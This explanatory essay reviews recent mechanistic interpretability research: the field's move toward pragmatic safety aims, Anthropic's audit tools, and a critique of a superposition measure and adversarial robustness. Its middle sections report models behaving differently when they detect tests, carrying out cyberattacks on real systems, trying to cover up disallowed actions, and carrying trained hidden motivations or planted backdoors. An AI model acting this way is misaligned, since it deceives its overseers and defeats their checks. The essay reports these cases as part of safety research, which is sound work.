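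In September 2025 the same journal published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. The 2024 review had summarised earlier work by many of them, and one, Arthur Conmy, had given feedback on it. Less than three months after *Open Problems* was published, Conmy, Chughtai and Nanda helped to announce a retreat from the field's original goal.

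### Is full reverse engineering achievable?

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and seven co-authors announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. The team now picks problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems in today's models. Its members advise starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new methods only when those fail.

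In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave a case from Anthropic as one reason for the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of a test, so its good behaviour in safety tests was hard to interpret. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this awareness and observed how the model behaved with that direction suppressed. This simple technique worked better than more complex ones and did not require explaining the mechanism.

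Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarised Nanda as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda's own words, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, are a little milder. Nanda said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and saw no realistic way to get the robust guarantees some people want, but thought that interpretability had already produced results useful for safety.

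On a sceptical reading, the review's largest hopes depended on a level of understanding that no one knows how to reach. Researchers also often study a simpler substitute for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder, and Barez and colleagues point out that failing to find deception in the substitute does not show that the original is free of it. But they also present the researcher Leo Gao's case for persisting. He argues that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden deception, so researchers should keep aiming for a full account, starting with loose measures of success and tightening them as methods improve. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short. His argument is a good reason to want full understanding, but it offers little evidence that such understanding is possible.

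Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar move. Its long-term agenda had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. Bereska and Gavves had recommended something similar to this second kind of research when they called top-down and hybrid analysis neglected.

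Lindsey's reasons are more encouraging than Nanda's because they are mostly about growing demand. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents, including its models' cyberattacks on real systems and their attempts to cover up disallowed actions.

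Anthropic had already used interpretability in its safety assessments earlier in 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6, it tried several methods as practical tools, including sparse autoencoder features. In its pre-release audits of that model and Claude Mythos Preview, it also used a newer technique, described in its paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written explanation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.

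In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, these explanations showed signs that it recognised the test 16% of the time, though its output never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations. The low rate in real conversations makes it unlikely that the method mentions tests indiscriminately, but it might partly be detecting how artificial the prompts look.

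In an artificial test, Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motivation and asked an automated auditor to uncover it. Using the new method, and without access to the training data behind the motivation, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time. Without the method, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The method's explanations sometimes contain invented details and can be false even when the reconstruction is accurate. Generating them also takes too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training.

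Probes have done much better on the easier problem of detecting when a planted backdoor is active in a language model. Barez and colleagues reported that linear probes scored above 99% on a measure where chance is 50%. Bereska and Gavves had proposed backdoors as a testbed for such detection, but cautioned that a backdoor changes behaviour abruptly, whereas real deception could be gradual and, at first, entirely internal.

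Optimism is therefore most justified about the review's more modest aims. Interpretability now helps developers catch some problems that behavioural tests miss, but it cannot certify that a model is safe. Most of these successes do not involve the complete, causal account of a network that Bereska and Gavves had in mind, and Anthropic's written explanations are closer to what they called concept-based interpretability.

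A few researchers think the ambitious goal is nearer than it looks. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues reported that neurons in language models are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation". This challenges the view, also taken in the review, that polysemantic neurons are the wrong units to study. Bereska and Gavves had written that if neurons were the basic units, understanding a whole network would be as tractable as characterising its neurons and their connections. That would still be an enormous job for a large model, but researchers could plausibly automate it. The finding is a few weeks old and comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company, so it is too early to say whether it will revive the original programme.

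## Measuring superposition and its link to adversarial robustness

When Bereska and Gavves wrote their review, researchers had no good way to measure how much superposition a real network contains. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure and used it to test one explanation of why tiny changes to an image can fool a network. Defining superposition as a quantity also partly answers the review's call for clearer concepts.

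Bereska conceived the project, developed the theory, ran all but one of the experiments and wrote the paper. Zoe Tzifa-Kratira, also at the University of Amsterdam, ran the remaining experiment, on grokking. Gavves supervised the project with Reza Samavi, who leads the Trustworthy AI Lab at Toronto Metropolitan University. Bereska did part of the research, including work on the core ideas, while visiting that lab. Samavi's website lists a talk Bereska gave there on mechanistic interpretability in September 2023, but it is unclear whether this was the same visit.

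### The hypothesis

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. In adversarial training, developers train a network on such inputs so that it learns to resist them. This helps, but researchers disagree about why networks are so vulnerable.

Superposition may be one reason neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so interference between overlapping features stays small, but an attacker can activate hundreds together. If 400 unrelated features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each by only 0.01 adds 0.4 to the target's reading.

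*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, gave early evidence for this idea. In small artificial networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension. If superposition makes networks easy to fool, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction. They say Elhage and colleagues predicted that the reduction would be universal. In the 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues were more cautious, writing that they were "hesitant to speculate" about how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

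### Effective features

In a toy model, researchers know the true features because they chose them. In a real network they have to estimate them, and Bereska and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder. Its training minimises

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

where x is the layer's activations, x′ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and zᵢ is the activation of dictionary entry i. The second term penalises activation, so an entry has to earn its activation by improving the reconstruction. Bereska and colleagues therefore treat total activation as a budget and calculate each feature's share of it over many inputs:

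pᵢ = total activation of feature i / total activation of all features

They then take the entropy H of these shares, convert it into a number of effective features F, and divide by the number of neurons N:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F = e^H

ψ = F / N

Suppose an autoencoder finds four features with shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Their entropy is about 1.213, so F is about 3.36. Four equal shares would give exactly 4, and F would approach 1 if a single feature accounted for nearly all the activation. ψ is about 1.68 in a layer of two neurons and about 0.84 in a layer of four. Only the two-neuron layer counts as having superposition, because its ψ is above 1.

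### Is F a number of neurons?

Bereska and colleagues describe F as the minimum number of neurons needed to encode the features without interference, and justify this with Shannon's source coding theorem. The theorem doesn't support that description. It gives the shortest average code length for a stream of symbols with known probabilities. If the four shares above were the probabilities of four symbols, the shortest code would average 1.75 bits per symbol. A code length in bits doesn't translate into a number of neurons, which output continuous values and often carry several features at once.

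In a more lopsided example, where one feature takes 90% of the activation and ten others take 1% each, F is about 1.74, so two neurons should be enough. But if all eleven features vary independently, the layer needs eleven neurons to give each feature a direction at right angles to the rest.

F is better understood as a diversity index. According to the paper's appendix, ecologists use the same formula to calculate the effective number of species in an ecosystem, and call it the Hill number of order 1. The Hill number of order 0 counts every species equally, while that of order 2 gives more weight to common ones. For the four shares in the example, these are 4 and 2.91, compared with 3.36 for order 1. In a layer of three neurons, whether ψ was above or below 1 would depend on the index used.

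Bereska and colleagues defend entropy by arguing that it has uniquely suitable mathematical properties, such as adding up across independent sets of features. These properties are good reasons to use it as an index, but they do not make it a count of neurons. Bereska and colleagues mainly recommend the measure for comparing networks, and it can still be useful for that.

### Validation and first uses

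For the main validation, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that each represented 20 features with 5 neurons, at different levels of sparsity. They calculated reference values from the models' own weights, then tried to recover them using only an autoencoder's activations. The recovered and reference values had a correlation of 0.94. When they applied an older measure, based on the size of the weights, to the autoencoder, it gave values of 0.1 to 0.7 instead of the expected 1 to 4.

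Using activations also avoids a problem that *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes in a related weight-based score, which can give a feature with almost no weight the same score as one with a whole dimension to itself. In the new measure, a feature that is hardly ever active has a share near zero.

The validation is good evidence that the autoencoder preserves differences between toy models, but weaker evidence about absolute values, because the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were twice as large.

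Bereska and colleagues then applied the measure in four other settings, and they call these results preliminary:

- **Dropout.** This training method switches off neurons at random, which encourages a network to spread each feature over several neurons. One might expect more superposition, but F fell by up to half. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the redundant copies leave room for fewer features. If so, neurons can become more polysemantic while superposition falls.
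- **Algorithmic tasks.** They compressed small transformers that reverse or sort sequences. ψ rose towards 1 but did not pass it, and further compression made the models fail. This is the best evidence that the boundary at 1 can mean something, though they had originally expected the models to show a range of superposition levels. They think superposition did not appear because these tasks use most of their features on most inputs.
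- **Grokking.** Some networks memorise their training examples and then, much later, suddenly learn the general rule. Tzifa-Kratira trained a network on addition modulo 53 and found that F dropped sharply at that point. The experiment used a single random seed.
- **Pythia-70M.** In this small language model, F peaked in an early layer, fell in the middle layers and rose again before a final decline. The paper gives two figures for the peak, 10,000 in a caption and 5,600 in the text. Its statement that the peak is 20 times the number of neurons fits only the larger figure, since the layer has 512 neurons. Neither figure is safe to cite without a correction.

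### What adversarial training did

For the main experiment, Bereska and colleagues trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The networks ranged from ones with a single hidden layer to ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. To create the altered images, they used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the pixels in whatever direction most increases the network's error while keeping the total change within a limit. They varied that limit, the number of classes and the width of the networks, trained a separate autoencoder for each layer, and tested three hypotheses:

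- adversarial training reduces superposition under all conditions;
- harder tasks shift its effect from adding features towards removing them;
- wider networks shift its effect from removing features towards adding them.

The results contradicted the first hypothesis and supported the other two. With two classes, adversarial training increased F, sometimes doubling it. With ten classes, F generally fell, by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the early layers. With three classes, mild adversarial training increased F and stronger training reduced it. On Fashion-MNIST, the harder of the two simple datasets, the results shifted further towards a reduction in F.

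Width had the opposite effect. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features regardless of the number of classes, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, F fell by up to half in the early layers but grew up to fourfold in the late ones. The growth disappeared when they cut the network to a quarter of its width. Their overall figure for a network weights each layer by its number of parameters, so the large overall increase in ResNet-18 mainly reflects its late layers, which contain most of its parameters.

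Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks fall into two regimes. In the "abundance" regime, a network has spare capacity and adds features that help it resist attacks. In the "scarcity" regime, it has to give up features. The researchers say the ratio of task demands to network capacity determines the regime, but they rank tasks by difficulty instead of calculating this ratio. Their account therefore predicts the direction of a trend, but not when a new network will switch regimes.

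Bereska and colleagues could not explain why F sometimes rose under mild training and then fell below its starting point, or why the gap between normal and altered images varied from negligible to large. Some two-class networks also had fewer effective features than three-class ones, against the general trend. The effect is less certain for the simpler fully connected networks (p around 0.09) than for convolutional ones (p below 0.02).

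### Does superposition cause vulnerability?

The paper's abstract presents these results as contradicting the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. That claim is too strong, and the main text more cautiously leaves the causal question to future work. The experiments are evidence against the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. But a network could represent more features and still become harder to fool if training rearranged them so that attackers had less interference to exploit. This change might not show up in F, which depends only on how the features divide up the activation, not on the angles between them.

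Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give an example of why the angles matter. Two networks each represent three classes in two dimensions, with classes 1 and 2 at right angles. Class 3 points halfway between them in the first network, and halfway between class 1 and the opposite of class 2 in the second. The best attack for turning class 1 into class 2 leaves the inputs for class 3 unchanged in the first network but changes them strongly in the second. If the three classes had equal shares of activation, ψ would be 1.5 in both networks.

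Their 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML makes a good case that superposition can cause vulnerability to adversarial attacks. They trained toy classifiers with a bottleneck of two neurons and increased the number of classes from two to eight. Accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% to 11.1%, and the attacks closely matched those they had calculated from the overlaps between features. In an independent replication, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.7%.

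Their evidence from image classifiers is less direct, as Arora et al. (2026) also point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. On CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues widened the bottleneck before the final layer from two neurons to ten, enough to give each class its own direction. The average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Over the same range, accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2%. Stevinson and colleagues infer that vulnerability to attack is not just a side effect of low capacity. That is reasonable, but removing most of the overlap in the final layer also barely improved robustness to attack. Overlap in earlier layers, or something else, might account for the remaining vulnerability.

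Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary, and they leave the effect of adversarial training on feature geometry to future work. Their findings are therefore compatible with those of Bereska and colleagues, who ask how the number of features changes when a network becomes more robust.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) conflicts more directly with the findings of Bereska and colleagues. Gorton and Lewis trained toy models with 100 features and 20 neurons and found that more superposition made the models more vulnerable, while adversarial training reduced superposition. They then studied ResNet-18 networks trained on the ImageNet photo dataset. Autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the robust networks more accurately at the same sparsity, which Gorton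 and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. Bereska and colleagues had found large increases in F in the late layers of the same type of network.

The two regimes could explain this difference. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so the same network might be short of capacity only on ImageNet. The toy models, with five features for every neuron, would be in the scarcity regime too. But the two groups also measured different things. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for the better reconstruction, but activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not their features overlapped. Measuring both quantities in the same networks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the different measures.

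Gorton and Lewis also found that adversarially trained toy models were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest. This supports the idea that the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training in the scarcity regime makes a network abandon features that are easy to disrupt. Elimadi gave toy models 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and the adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. The design made this result likely, because the attacks were large enough to change a weak feature by several times its normal size. The proposed mechanism also does not explain why networks with spare capacity gain features.

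A more decisive experiment would change superposition directly in a realistic network and then measure the network's robustness. Gorton and Lewis say they have no method for doing this. Bereska and colleagues suggest network designs that discourage superposition, but they have not tried this approach.

### Errors from the autoencoder

Bereska and colleagues, like Gorton and Lewis, rely on sparse autoencoders for their evidence from real networks, but these do not always recover a network's true features. A common error is to split a single feature between several dictionary entries. If the autoencoder split the largest feature in the earlier example into two equal halves, F would rise from 3.36 to 4.76. In a layer of four neurons, ψ would rise from 0.84 to 1.19, which would indicate superposition although the network had not changed. The circle of weekdays discussed in the 2024 review could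 cause a similar error, since an autoencoder may need several entries to cover it.

Splitting becomes more likely with larger dictionaries. *Interpretability as Compression*, a 2024 paper that Bereska and colleagues cite as the closest earlier work, warned that training autoencoders only for accurate reconstruction and sparsity favours extremely wide ones. Bereska and colleagues checked for this on a network with 64 hidden neurons. As the dictionary grew, F levelled off when λ was at least 0.1 but kept rising when λ was 0.01. When λ was 10, the autoencoder suppressed the features entirely.

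Autoencoders can also weaken some features and lose others, which distorts the shares from which Bereska and colleagues calculate F. Cui, Zhang and colleagues showed mathematically in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that standard autoencoders generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

Bereska and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and recommend comparing only networks measured with the same autoencoder settings. This removes an error that affects every network equally, but adversarial training may change the error. For instance, they used the same λ of 0.1 throughout, but its effect depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling all the activations quadruples the reconstruction term but only doubles the penalty. This makes the penalty relatively weaker, and a weak penalty allowed F to keep growing in the dictionary test. If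 adversarial training made activations larger in wide networks, some of the apparent growth in features could come from this. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations before training their autoencoders, but Bereska and colleagues do not mention doing so. Repeating the main experiment with standardised activations would be a fairly easy way to find out whether the scale matters.
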